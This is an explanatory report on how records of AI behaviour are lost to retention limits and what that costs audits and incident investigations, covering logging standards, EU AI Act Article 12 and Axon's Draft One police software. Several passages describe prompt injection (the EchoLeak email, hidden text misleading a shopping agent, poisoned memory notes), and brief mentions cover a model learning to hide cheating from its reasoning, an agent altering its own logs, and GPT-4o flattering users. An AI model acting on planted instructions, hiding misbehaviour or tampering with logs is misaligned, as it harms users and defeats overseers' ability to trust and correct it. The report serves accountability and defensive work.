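# Short-Lived Records of AI Behaviour: What Audits and Incident Investigations Lose When Outputs and Logs Are Deleted

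## The records an AI system leaves and how they disappear

When a person asks an AI chatbot a question, the software usually stores several copies of the exchange while producing the answer. These copies are the main evidence of what an AI system did once people began using it. Companies keep them to run the service and catch misuse but delete many within weeks, and someone who needs them may not start looking until months later.

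An *output* is whatever a model produces in response to an input, whether text, an image, code, or a tool call (an instruction to other software). The *activity log* is the stored record of the inputs and outputs of a model and the software around it, with times and identifiers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that passes messages between the model and its tools. A *transcript* is the activity log of one conversation, or of one run of an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks through tools with little supervision), in order. It includes the model's reasoning text if that was stored. The *retention period* is how long an organisation keeps a record before routinely deleting it. An *ephemeral record* is one that will soon be lost or unusable unless someone acts to keep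 it.

### One request and its copies

Suppose a traveller asks a travel agency's chatbot whether she can still cancel a flight without a fee. The agency runs the chatbot but rents the model from a provider. Its software sends her question to the model through an API, a channel built for programs.

Along with her sentence, the software sends the model a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the earlier turns of the conversation, her booking details and a list of the tools the model may call. The model first calls a search tool, and the software fetches the airline's cancellation page and feeds the text back. The model then produces some reasoning, which the traveller may never see, and calls the airline's booking system, which cancels the flight and returns a confirmation. Finally, the model writes the two sentences that appear on her screen, telling her that cancellation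 was free and that the flight is cancelled.

Almost every step creates copies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, distinguishes between two kinds of stored data. The logs it keeps to detect abuse may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, while "application state" is the data a feature must store to work. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists storage feature by feature. The traveller's request would create roughly the following copies.

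| Copy | Who holds it | What normally ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the screen, or a screenshot | The traveller | She closes the window or loses the picture |
| Chat history and the application's database | The travel agency | The traveller deletes the chat, or the agency's retention period runs out |
| Operational log of the chatbot software | The agency, or a monitoring company it pays | Routine deletion |
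| Abuse-monitoring log | The model provider | Routine deletion, by default within 30 days at OpenAI |
| Stored conversations, files and agent sessions | The model provider | Often only a deletion by the customer; Anthropic has no automatic deletion for its managed agent sessions |
| Short-lived working copies | The model provider | Expiry: at OpenAI, roughly 10 minutes for a response awaiting collection and at most 24 hours for a prompt cache |
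| Logs of the search service, the website and the booking system | The search company, the publisher, the airline | Each company's own policy |
| Backups | Whoever held the original | Expiry on a separate cycle, often after the original has gone |

The prompt cache is less useful as evidence than its name suggests. Providers use it to avoid processing the same long input twice. Anthropic describes its contents as numerical representations of the input and cryptographic hashes, a kind of fingerprint. An investigator could not read either directly as text.

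How much each party can see depends on its role. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, note that the deployer, which operates the system and offers it to users, generally has access to all the outputs, while a tool provider sees only the part that involves its own service. The deployer could in principle see all the inputs too, but may choose not to store them for privacy reasons. Here the agency is the deployer. The airline can confirm that the agency's software cancelled the booking at a certain minute, but it has no way of knowing that the traveller had only asked whether cancelling was free.

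Sometimes the user has the most complete copy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stores session transcripts in plain text on the user's machine for 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

### Five ways to lose a record

Often nobody made a record. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the logs and measurements that software produces as it runs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that logging tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because this content is sensitive and often large, and because storage costs or regulation may prevent it. Developers have to turn on the capture of this content, and of a tool call's arguments and result. With the default settings, the agency's log could show that the booking tool ran, which model was used and how many tokens (word fragments) the model processed, but not which booking the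 tool cancelled.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar log that records a database call but not the query or the returned data. In their terms, the log covers the action, but nobody can recover the action from it. They also point out that a missing approval step could mean either that nobody approved the action or that the software does not record approvals. Telling these apart may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

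A contract can have the same effect. Under a *zero data retention* agreement, a provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a promise not to retain prompts or responses once a request is complete, though the company still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company began requiring retention for its most capable models in June 2026, with some organisations exempt. These terms bind the provider, but the customer can still keep a complete transcript, so an investigator who hears that a system ran under zero data retention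 still has reason to ask the deployer for one.

Routine deletion causes another large share of the losses. The retention period runs from the event, but nobody looks for the record until somebody suspects a problem. The time between the event and the first suspicion is the *detection lag*. If the traveller learns at the airport, seven weeks later, that she has no seat, a log that keeps entries for 30 days no longer contains her request.

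Providers keep some material for longer, but they select it for their own purposes. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that when the company's classifiers flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, it keeps inputs and outputs for up to two years and classification scores for up to seven. A score can therefore remain for years after the text is deleted. An honest mistake about a flight doesn't violate the usage policy, so this exception would probably not save the traveller's transcript.

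Users also remove records themselves. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats already separated from the account. Neither the user nor support staff can restore the chat, though the company may still hold it for some days. Files saved separately are not deleted with the chat, and backups may hold a deleted file for up to 30 more days.

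A *temporary chat* is a conversation that the service leaves out of the user's history from the start. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a user who leaves the chat without saving it cannot reopen it from the history, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If a tool sends data to another company, that company may keep it for longer under its own privacy policy. People choose temporary chats for good reasons, often before they know that the answer will matter.

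A record may also survive in a form that nobody can search or connect to other records. Human reviewers read some conversations with Google's assistant Gemini, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that the company keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even after the user deletes her activity. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before passing them to outside reviewers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that chats users have released for training may remain in de-identified form for up to five years. Such chats can help someone study an assistant's general behaviour, but a user may have no way to find her own conversation unless the text identifies her.

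Encryption can also keep investigators from reading a record. OpenAI has announced an option to store prompts and responses encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Its staff have no copy of the keys, so an investigator would need the customer's cooperation.

More often, the log lacks an identifier. OpenTelemetry provides a field for a conversation identifier that links messages together, but logging tools are expected to fill it in only when the identifier is readily available. The problem is harder when several agents work together. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which uses an outside component to fetch sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not who started the task. A survey, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), classifies logging methods by whether they capture interactions that cross from one agent or component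 to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that directs the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. This is sensible, though the operator cannot compel an outside airline or search company to keep its own records.

Finally, a transcript may survive intact after the model or system prompt behind it has changed. Ezell and colleagues give two examples from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and made it excessively flattering. The company could say only that several training changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause this. In May, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to raise an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who had only the visible turns of such a conversation would see the subject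 change abruptly but not see why. An investigator also needs the system prompt in use that day and the *model snapshot*, the exact stored version of the model then running.

Web pages change too. If the traveller's transcript contains only the address of the airline's page, and the airline has since rewritten its cancellation rules, nobody can tell from the transcript whether the model misread the page or repeated it correctly.

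### Why a screenshot is not enough

Other sites quote published web pages, search engines store them and web archives collect them, but a chatbot's answer typically has only one reader. An outsider therefore usually has no independent copy to consult. Nor can they reliably get the same answer by asking the same question, because the software may add different material to the input. In ChatGPT, that material can include memories from earlier conversations, custom instructions and plugins. Even with personalisation off, OpenAI may use limited context from earlier conversations for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

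A screenshot is worth having because it may be the only evidence of what the user saw, but it leaves out the system prompt, the tool results and usually the reasoning. It also doesn't show temporary conditions that affected the response. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but falls back on generic advice when the order system limits its requests. The advice on the screen would look much the same whether or not the agent had been able to look up the orders.

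The cause of a security failure may appear only in the hidden part of the record. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email with concealed instructions could make the assistant disclose private data without the user doing anything. The same authors argue that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning traces to diagnose it properly, none of which appeared in the public advisories.

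Users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation number, which lets the company find the matching log if it still exists. An AI system's actions are easier to trace than its words. The cancelled flight left an entry in the airline's system, but bad advice about the fee might have left no record outside the agency and its model provider.

### Audits and incident investigations

An *incident investigation* tries to establish what happened in one case and why. An *audit* checks a system's behaviour across many cases against a stated standard. Nian and colleagues also use "auditing" for reconstructing single cases, but the two tasks require different records. The investigator of the cancelled flight needs the traveller's own transcript. An auditor who wants to know how often the chatbot cancels bookings without a clear request needs a representative sample of all travellers' transcripts,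 which doesn't have to include hers.

Suppose the agency handles a million conversations and keeps a random one in a hundred. The auditor has 10,000 transcripts, enough to measure an error rate of 2% to within about 0.3 percentage points, but there is only a 1% chance that the conversation an investigator needs was kept. If the agency instead keeps only the conversations that drew a complaint or an automatic flag, an investigator of one of those cases has the transcript, but the auditor can no longer estimate how common the fault is, because the ordinary conversations are missing.

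Records are rarely lost at random. Users choose which chats to delete, and the customers with zero data retention include organisations that handle health data and financial records. The surviving transcripts may therefore under-represent the settings where mistakes do the most harm.

Some faults cannot be seen in any single record. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens and hires job candidates over a long period, where bias would be visible only across its decisions as a whole. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. To find either pattern, investigators need many records, linked well enough to compare and kept long enough that the early ones still exist when the later ones are made.

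### Two simple answers

People can sometimes find out what a deployed system did even after a record is lost, depending on what is in dispute. Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable unless it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. They observe that people can gather surviving evidence after the event but cannot recreate what nobody captured. Yet their own experiments recovered part of the information about responsibility without conventional logs, and the traveller could still turn to the airline. With such evidence, it is easier to establish whether a cancellation took place than whether she asked for it.

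Running a model again does not reliably replace a deleted transcript. Ezell and colleagues say that a faithful reconstruction requires the same model version, the same runtime environment and the complete inputs, and the deleted transcript contained those inputs. OpenTelemetry notes that fixing the seed, the number that controls the model's random choices, only makes the same result more likely. An agency that has deleted the traveller's transcript can put her question to its current model, with the current prompt and the airline's current page, but this shows only what the chatbot would do today.

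## Choosing what to record

A developer has to decide what an AI system will record before anyone knows what will go wrong with it. Storing everything costs money and exposes private conversations, so in practice the developer is choosing which questions an investigator can answer later. The same wrong result can come from a malicious web page, a badly worded system prompt, a faulty tool or a change to the model. These causes need different remedies and leave evidence in different records.

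### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that links possible causes of an incident to the records needed to test them. They took the idea from accident investigation. In aviation, for example, investigators look beyond the pilot's mistake to the conditions that led to it, the pilot's supervision and the airline's management. For AI agents, the framework distinguishes system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

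*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same whoever is using it. They include the training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt and the *scaffolding*, the code that assembles the model's input, passes its output to tools and checks both. *Contextual factors* are specific to one occasion, such as an ambiguous request, an unavailable tool or a web page with false information. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in how the agent carried out the task.

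Cognitive errors can be failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant adding card payments to a website. It might overlook suitable existing code, or fail to grasp that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly. It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available, or leave out error handling. These terms describe only behaviour, and the framework doesn't assume that an agent has anything like a human mind.

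A single incident can have contextual, system and cognitive causes. In a *prompt injection*, for example, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. The page with the planted text is a contextual factor, the scaffolding's failure to filter it is a system factor, and the agent's compliance is a cognitive error. The developer could improve the filter, block the site or retrain the model, but needs to know more than that the agent complied to choose between these fixes.

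Investigators test these explanations with activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. In the activity log, the user's request and outside material such as web pages help to test contextual causes. The system prompt and scaffolding logs help to test system causes. The model's reasoning, responses and actions, along with times and identifiers, help to test every kind of cause. System documentation should include a change log for each version, so investigators can see whether an update to the training or the code came shortly before the problem.

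Tool information covers which tool the agent used, in which version and with what access, and any errors the tool returned. It also covers the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Some of this is missing from activity logs. For example, when an agent operates a browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which would not show that the user had agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer such details.

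They also separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer should keep. A report can contain a redacted log, the exact model version and a basic description of the tools. The developer keeps the complete inputs and outputs and shares them if investigators ask. A short public report therefore doesn't show that the evidence is gone.

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data, shows how little an outsider can conclude from public information alone. Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the published advisories and could give only partial answers about system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The system's scaffolding had neither caught the malicious input nor stopped confidential information from reaching an outsider, but its design is not public. An attacker could place instructions in an inbox that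 Copilot could read, but nobody had properly described which emails would work. The model may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

The last uncertainty affects which repair is needed. A model that cannot tell whose instructions it is reading may need clearer separation between the user's words and other text, while one that identifies an attack and still complies probably needs different training. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but outsiders cannot tell from the advisories whether the fix removed the cause or only blocked one way of exploiting it. Microsoft may well have records that would answer this, in which case outsiders cannot check because the records are undisclosed, not because they were deleted.

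Public incident databases have a similar limit, because they draw on news articles and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. The two could fall into the same category in a database that records only the type of harm and a broad technical cause, although the faults would need different fixes.

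### A wrong purchase, with one record missing at a time

An invented example shows the value of each record. A man asks a shopping agent to buy a black ink cartridge for his Model 300 printer. The agent reads a product-comparison page, searches a shop's catalogue through a tool and orders a Model 300X cartridge, which does not fit his printer.

Suppose the company that runs the agent kept everything. The page text includes a line, in white letters on a white background, that tells shopping assistants the 300X cartridge has replaced the 300. In the reasoning text, the agent cites the page and concludes that the 300X is the right choice. The shop's reply lists both cartridges as in stock and describes the 300X as fitting only the 300X printer. The system prompt allows a close substitute when the exact item is unavailable. The provider had introduced the model version three days earlier.

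With these records, the investigator can give a fairly full account. Someone planted a false statement, the scaffolding let it through, and the agent relied on it even though the catalogue contradicted it. The rule about substitutes probably didn't contribute, because the right cartridge was in stock. The investigator doesn't yet know whether the new model is easier to fool than the old one, but knows which two versions to compare.

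The table shows what happens if one record is missing and the others survive.

| Missing record | Explanations that the investigator can no longer tell apart |
|---|---|
| Page text | Someone planted the false statement; the site made an honest mistake; the page was correct and the agent misread it |
| System prompt | The company told the agent to favour the 300X; the company told it to check that parts fit, and it failed to do so; the company gave no instruction on the point |
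| Reasoning text | The agent acted on the planted line; the agent confused two similar product names and would have made the same mistake with an honest page |
| Tool reply | The catalogue contained a warning and the agent ordered anyway; the catalogue wrongly listed the 300X as fitting; the tool returned an error and the agent had nothing to check against |
| Model version | The recent update introduced the weakness; the weakness is months old and affects many earlier purchases |

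Like the airline's page in the earlier example, the comparison page may have changed since the agent read it. Even a copy in a web archive may not help, because a website can send different text to different visitors. The useful record is therefore the text the agent received.

Reasoning text is informative, but Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. They also cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide the bad behaviour. So if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention a rule in the system prompt, that doesn't prove the rule had no effect. This is why the table shows so many questions left unanswered when the system prompt is missing, even if the reasoning is intact. Replay, which means running the same model again with and without the planted line,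 could give stronger evidence, but it needs the other records as well.

Without the model version, an investigator can still give nearly the same account of this purchase, but can't tell whether other customers are at risk, whether the current model has the same weakness, or whether this case belongs with others. A version label takes up a few bytes, so there is little reason not to store it, though it helps only if the provider can still identify that version.

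One record can also partly stand in for another. If the page text is missing, the reasoning text still shows that the agent attributed its choice to the page. If both are missing, the investigator has a correct catalogue entry and a wrong order, with almost nothing to connect them. The shop may also have kept its own copy of the catalogue reply. A company that cannot afford to store everything could reasonably prioritize records that nobody else will have, such as the system prompt and the reasoning.

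### Memory, delegation and identity

The shopping agent above worked alone, started with no memory of earlier sessions and finished within minutes. Many other agents keep notes between sessions, pass tasks to other agents and act through accounts with different permissions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists what a report on a security incident with such an agent should contain, based on input from 23 experts in universities and industry. The researchers call their list preliminary, and it rests on considered opinion, not on an experiment that compared investigations with and without each record.

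They particularly emphasise the *context*, all the text and data available to the model. An attacker's manipulation may exist there only briefly, before or during the run, and leave no trace. They therefore want developers to store the full context in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, together with the reasoning text.

A log of the day's events can miss a cause that lies in the agent's memory. Suppose the shopping agent had read the false statement three weeks earlier, while looking for printer paper, and saved it as a note. On the day of the purchase, every page it read was accurate. The log of that run might show the agent retrieving the note but not where the note came from. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for a record of everything the agent reads from memory, every change it makes to memory, and the origin of outside data. A version number is enough for material that the agent cannot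 change. The developer has to keep the content itself if the agent can write to the memory or if no version numbers exist.

They also want the whole chain of delegation recorded, back to the person or agent that started the task. In the example, the man might have spoken to a household assistant that passed the job to the shopping agent and wrote "300X" where he had said "300". The shopping agent would then have followed its instructions correctly, so its own log would show no error, and the mistake would be visible only in the messages between the two agents.

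The record of each tool call should show whose identity the agent was using. An agent may act as the user, with all the user's permissions, or through its own account with narrower permissions. If the shopping agent had also changed the man's delivery address, knowing which identity it used would help an investigator tell whether someone had given it too much access or it had got around a restriction. The list includes the authentication tokens, the digital keys that give access to an account. Storing working keys in a log is dangerous, and the paper acknowledges the conflict between confidentiality and tracing. A developer could reduce the danger by recording an identifier for each key instead of the key itself.

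Design documents cannot replace these records, because an agent chooses its tools while it runs. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. They want the report to cover which tools the agent could have used and which it did use, as well as how much autonomy it could have exercised and how much it did. For example, a company's documents may state that a person approves every purchase, but the log is needed to check whether anyone did.

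A detailed log can still be hard to interpret. An entry may record that an agent clicked at a certain point on a web page, which means little to a reader who can't see what was there. Recording that the agent clicked the "approve" button is much more useful. The clocks in a distributed system may also be out of sync, so the order of events can be uncertain. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs, so it's better to keep them where the agent can't write to them.

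Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items developers should be required to log and how much activity before and after an incident the logs should cover. They also warn that fuller logs create a new target for thieves. Like Ezell and colleagues, they distinguish the evidence a developer preserves from the smaller part it discloses.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, but it leaves most of the content open. Under *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but probably not a shopping agent.

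Article 12 requires logs that help people identify situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and let the deployer monitor how it operates.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. They need to include input data only where the system found a match, so an investigator with the minimum log could examine a false match but not a face that the system missed.

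Other high-risk systems have no such list. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and neither do the related provisions, which require logs to be kept for at least six months. A provider could argue that a log complies without reasoning text or tool replies, as long as it serves the three purposes.

Technical standards may narrow this freedom. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2026 draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. An account is sufficient if it lets an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs that meet this standard might not explain why something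 went wrong. For example, they could confirm that a recruitment system ran in its approved version and on its intended task, but not show that it rejected a candidate because it misread a CV.

Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability is appropriate, taking into account the dangerous situations it has identified. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a log based on this definition could explicitly record a skipped approval step.

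Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither the draft nor the international logging standard beside it was final in June 2026. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary of recent amendments by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the legal duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date of its standard, which would give providers about six months to adapt their logs before the duties apply.

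Even a complete technical log may leave out what the people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors is not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check what. It proposes also logging transfers of authority, human checks, corrections and who made the final decision. The paper illustrates this with an invented hiring process and one public dispute, so it shows that the gap can occur but not how often. Police departments in the United States have since faced a version of this problem.

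### Draft One and the missing first draft

Axon, a large supplier of police body cameras, makes Draft One. The product uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. It does not process the video. The officer edits the draft, fills in marked gaps and signs a statement that they have reviewed it.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and public records from police agencies. It found that Axon's Draft One saved neither the AI's original draft nor the edited versions. Officers who used another company's records system copied the finished text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. Apart from the officer's memory, nothing showed which sentences the AI had written. If an officer had generated several drafts from the same recording,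 nobody could check whether they differed.

EFF opposes the use of AI to write police reports, but it and Axon agree that Axon does not store the AI's original draft. At a roundtable, an Axon product manager said this was "by design", to avoid "more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices" and to spare customers from worrying about extra copies. Another Axon representative compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report he types.

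The comparison works for the officer's own revisions but less well for the first draft, which another party's software produced and whose content the officer may never have thought or said. EFF makes the same point and goes further, concluding that Axon designed the product to prevent audits. The roundtable remarks show that Axon left out the drafts on purpose, partly to spare its customers from having to disclose them. Axon's manual also gives a more ordinary reason to limit copies, which is to keep reports from being stored outside the police department's own records system.

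Draft One's audit log showed when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the product's settings. A supervisor could use it to confirm that a particular officer had used Draft One, but not to find out what the AI had written. According to EFF's review of the manuals, departments also couldn't export a list of all officers who had used the product or all reports written with it.

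Some agencies found a way around this. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure sentence in each report. It searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such rule and told EFF that they could not produce a list. The police department in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find its reports and could not get the data without help from Axon, which supplied it and explained that it tracked use of the tool internally.

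Losing an AI's draft matters most when its mistake is believable. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a police report in Heber City, Utah, in which AI software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a film playing in the background. That error was easy to spot, but if the film had been a crime drama, the software might have attributed a character's threat to a suspect, and an officer in a hurry might have left it in. Someone reviewing the case months later would need both the audio and the AI's draft to find out where the threat came from.

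California has since required police agencies to keep the first draft. Police1 reported that the governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code. If an officer uses AI to write all or part of a report, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The section defines a first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies both the person who used the AI and any footage used for the report. The report itself must name the AI program and state that AI helped to write it, and the officer must sign to verify the facts.

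The May revision of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a new feature, announced for December 2025, that can retain the original AI draft. Only law enforcement in the United States can use it, and an administrator has to turn it on. Axon says it left the setting off by default so that agencies could first update their policies and retention schedules. A department in a state without such a law can leave it off. The guide also describes a report that shows Draft One use across an organisation, which addresses part of EFF's earlier criticism.

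With the first draft, an investigator can compare the recording, the AI's version and the report the officer signed. A false statement that appears in both the AI's version and the signed report probably came from the software or its input, and the officer failed to correct it. If it appears only in the signed report, someone or something added it later. EFF warned in December 2025 that an officer whose testimony contradicted his report could blame the AI for the difference. A stored draft lets an investigator check that excuse, but the California law expressly excludes the draft from counting as the officer's own statement.

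Auditors also benefit, because they can sample reports and count how many errors the AI made and how many of them officers corrected. Much of the evidence so far has been anecdotal, such as the emails Techdirt describes in which Lafayette officers complained that a related Axon product got names and number plates wrong. The amount of editing is a poor measure of care, though. Departments can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but Draft One counts moving words around as a change, so an officer can meet the target without correcting anything.

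The law leaves two gaps that we would expect from the shopping example. One concerns later AI drafts. Draft One lets an officer ask for a shorter or longer version, or add details and try again. A sentence that is missing from the first draft but present in the signed report could therefore come from the officer or from a later AI version. The bill as introduced in the California Legislature would have closed this gap by requiring agencies to keep all drafts created before the final report.

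Before Draft One generates a narrative, the officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon does not store these details either, although the audit trail shows whether the officer provided any. Suppose the first draft states that a man reached for his waistband, but nobody mentions this on the recording. If the audit trail shows that the officer added nothing, the software probably invented it. If the officer added something, the investigator cannot tell whether the officer reported the movement or the software made it up.

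## Setting how long to keep records

California law requires police to keep an AI's first draft of a police report for as long as they keep the official report, but most AI logs have a fixed retention period instead. That period determines how late someone can discover a problem and still find a record of it.

### The share of incidents with a surviving record

A log entry still exists when someone looks for it only if the detection lag, L, is no longer than the retention period, R, both measured in days. Across many incidents, the share with a surviving record is therefore the share with lags of R or less. The traveller's lag was 49 days, so a 60-day log would still have contained the request that had been deleted from a 30-day log.

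Turning this into percentages requires an assumption about how lags vary. A simple one is the exponential distribution, under which a hidden incident is equally likely to come to light on any day, however long it has been hidden. If the average lag is m days, the share of incidents with a surviving record is:

share = 1 − e^(−R/m)

If the average lag is 90 days, a company that keeps its logs for 30 days still has the record in about 28% of incidents. The share rises to 63% if it keeps them for 90 days, 86% for 180 days, and 98% for 365 days.

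Each extra month of storage helps less than the one before. Keeping records for 90 days instead of 30 saves the record in another 35 of every 100 incidents, while keeping them for 365 days instead of 180 saves it in about 12 more. Saving the record in 90% of incidents takes 207 days of storage, and 99% takes 414. The volume of stored conversations grows roughly in proportion to the retention period, and so does the amount a thief could steal.

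A company can also shorten the lag. The formula depends only on the ratio of R to m, so halving the average lag helps as much as doubling the retention period. If the travel agency had emailed a confirmation of every cancellation, the traveller would probably have noticed the mistake the same day, and a 30-day log would have been enough. Confirmations expose less private data than longer storage does, but they only work for mistakes that a user can recognise.

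### How long problems stay hidden

The exponential curve and the 90-day average are illustrative assumptions. Real lags can be longer. One AI incident from January 2026 came to light only in August, at least 182 days later. A single case is weak evidence of the typical lag, but computer security has measured figures.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins and publishes the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden back door for network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days.

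These figures differ so much partly because some attackers want a quick result and others want to stay hidden. A gang that locks a company's files has to reveal itself to collect a ransom, while a spy does not. AI incidents probably also vary in how long they take to be noticed. The man who ordered a printer cartridge finds out when the wrong one arrives, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that the software misread her CV.

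The table applies the exponential formula to Mandiant's two medians as well as to the invented 90-day average.

| Retention period | Average lag of 90 days | Median lag of 14 days | Median lag of 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 77% | 16% |
| 90 days | 63% | 99% | 40% |
| 180 days | 86% | over 99% | 64% |
| 365 days | 98% | over 99% | 87% |

Only the medians were measured. With a median lag of 122 days, a 90-day log misses at least half the cases, whatever the shape of the curve. The other percentages in the last two columns could be far off if real lags have a longer tail than the assumed curve.

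Mandiant's medians may also understate the problem because they cover only intrusions that somebody noticed. Kutscher writes that when intruders stay for nearly 400 days, standard 90-day logs leave an organisation unable to see how they got in or how far they went. An investigator might then date the break-in too late. Mandiant recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days. It sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, but the gap between 90 days and nearly 400 also supports keeping logs longer.

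Short retention also distorts the picture of what goes wrong. Suppose 80 of every 100 incidents are quick, with a median lag of 14 days, and 20 are slow, with a median lag of 122 days. With a 30-day log, about 62 of the quick incidents and 3 of the slow ones still have a record. Slow incidents are 20% of the total but only about 5% of those that anyone can investigate. A company that learned only from these cases would put too little effort into the faults that are hardest to notice.

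### Harm that builds up slowly

The incidents discussed so far each happened at a single moment, but many harms consist of a series of events. In those cases, part of the record can survive after the rest has been deleted.

Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects applicants for 120 days, and the company notices 30 days after the last wrong rejection. If the company keeps logs for 90 days, they cover the 30 days since the problem ended and only the last 60 days of the problem itself. The company has already deleted the logs from the first 60 days, including those from the day the problem began, when an update or a new instruction may have caused it.

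If the episode lasted D days and someone noticed it L days after the last event, the surviving part is:

surviving part = (R − L) / D

The result cannot go below zero or above one. A complete record requires R to be at least D + L, which is 150 days in this example. A 30-day log would contain nothing about the episode.

Even when most records of an incident survive, the most important ones can be missing. If an intruder has been active in a network for 400 days when someone discovers them, a 365-day log covers 91% of that time but lacks the first five weeks, including the break-in.

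This problem particularly affects AI agents with a memory. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a six-month log may expire before anyone notices that an attacker has compromised an agent in small steps. If the shopping agent had saved its false note in January and relied on it in September, a six-month log would no longer show where the note came from.

A developer could avoid this by starting the retention period for such an entry only when the agent deletes the note. The entry would then last at least as long as the note. This would take little storage, because an agent saves notes far less often than it reads pages.

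Routine deletion also continues after someone becomes suspicious. If the recruitment company spends three weeks deciding whether the complaints are serious, it loses another three weeks of its oldest records unless somebody orders the deletion to stop.

### When several companies hold the parts

A full reconstruction often needs records from more than one company. In the case of the cancelled flight, suppose the travel agency keeps its transcript for 365 days, the search company keeps the page text it returned for 90 days, and the model provider keeps the reasoning text for 30 days. From day 31, nobody can reconstruct the whole sequence.

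With an average lag of 90 days, the agency's transcript survives in 98% of incidents, but a full reconstruction is possible in only 28%. If the agency kept its transcripts for two years, the 28% figure would not change, because a full reconstruction depends on the record that is deleted soonest.

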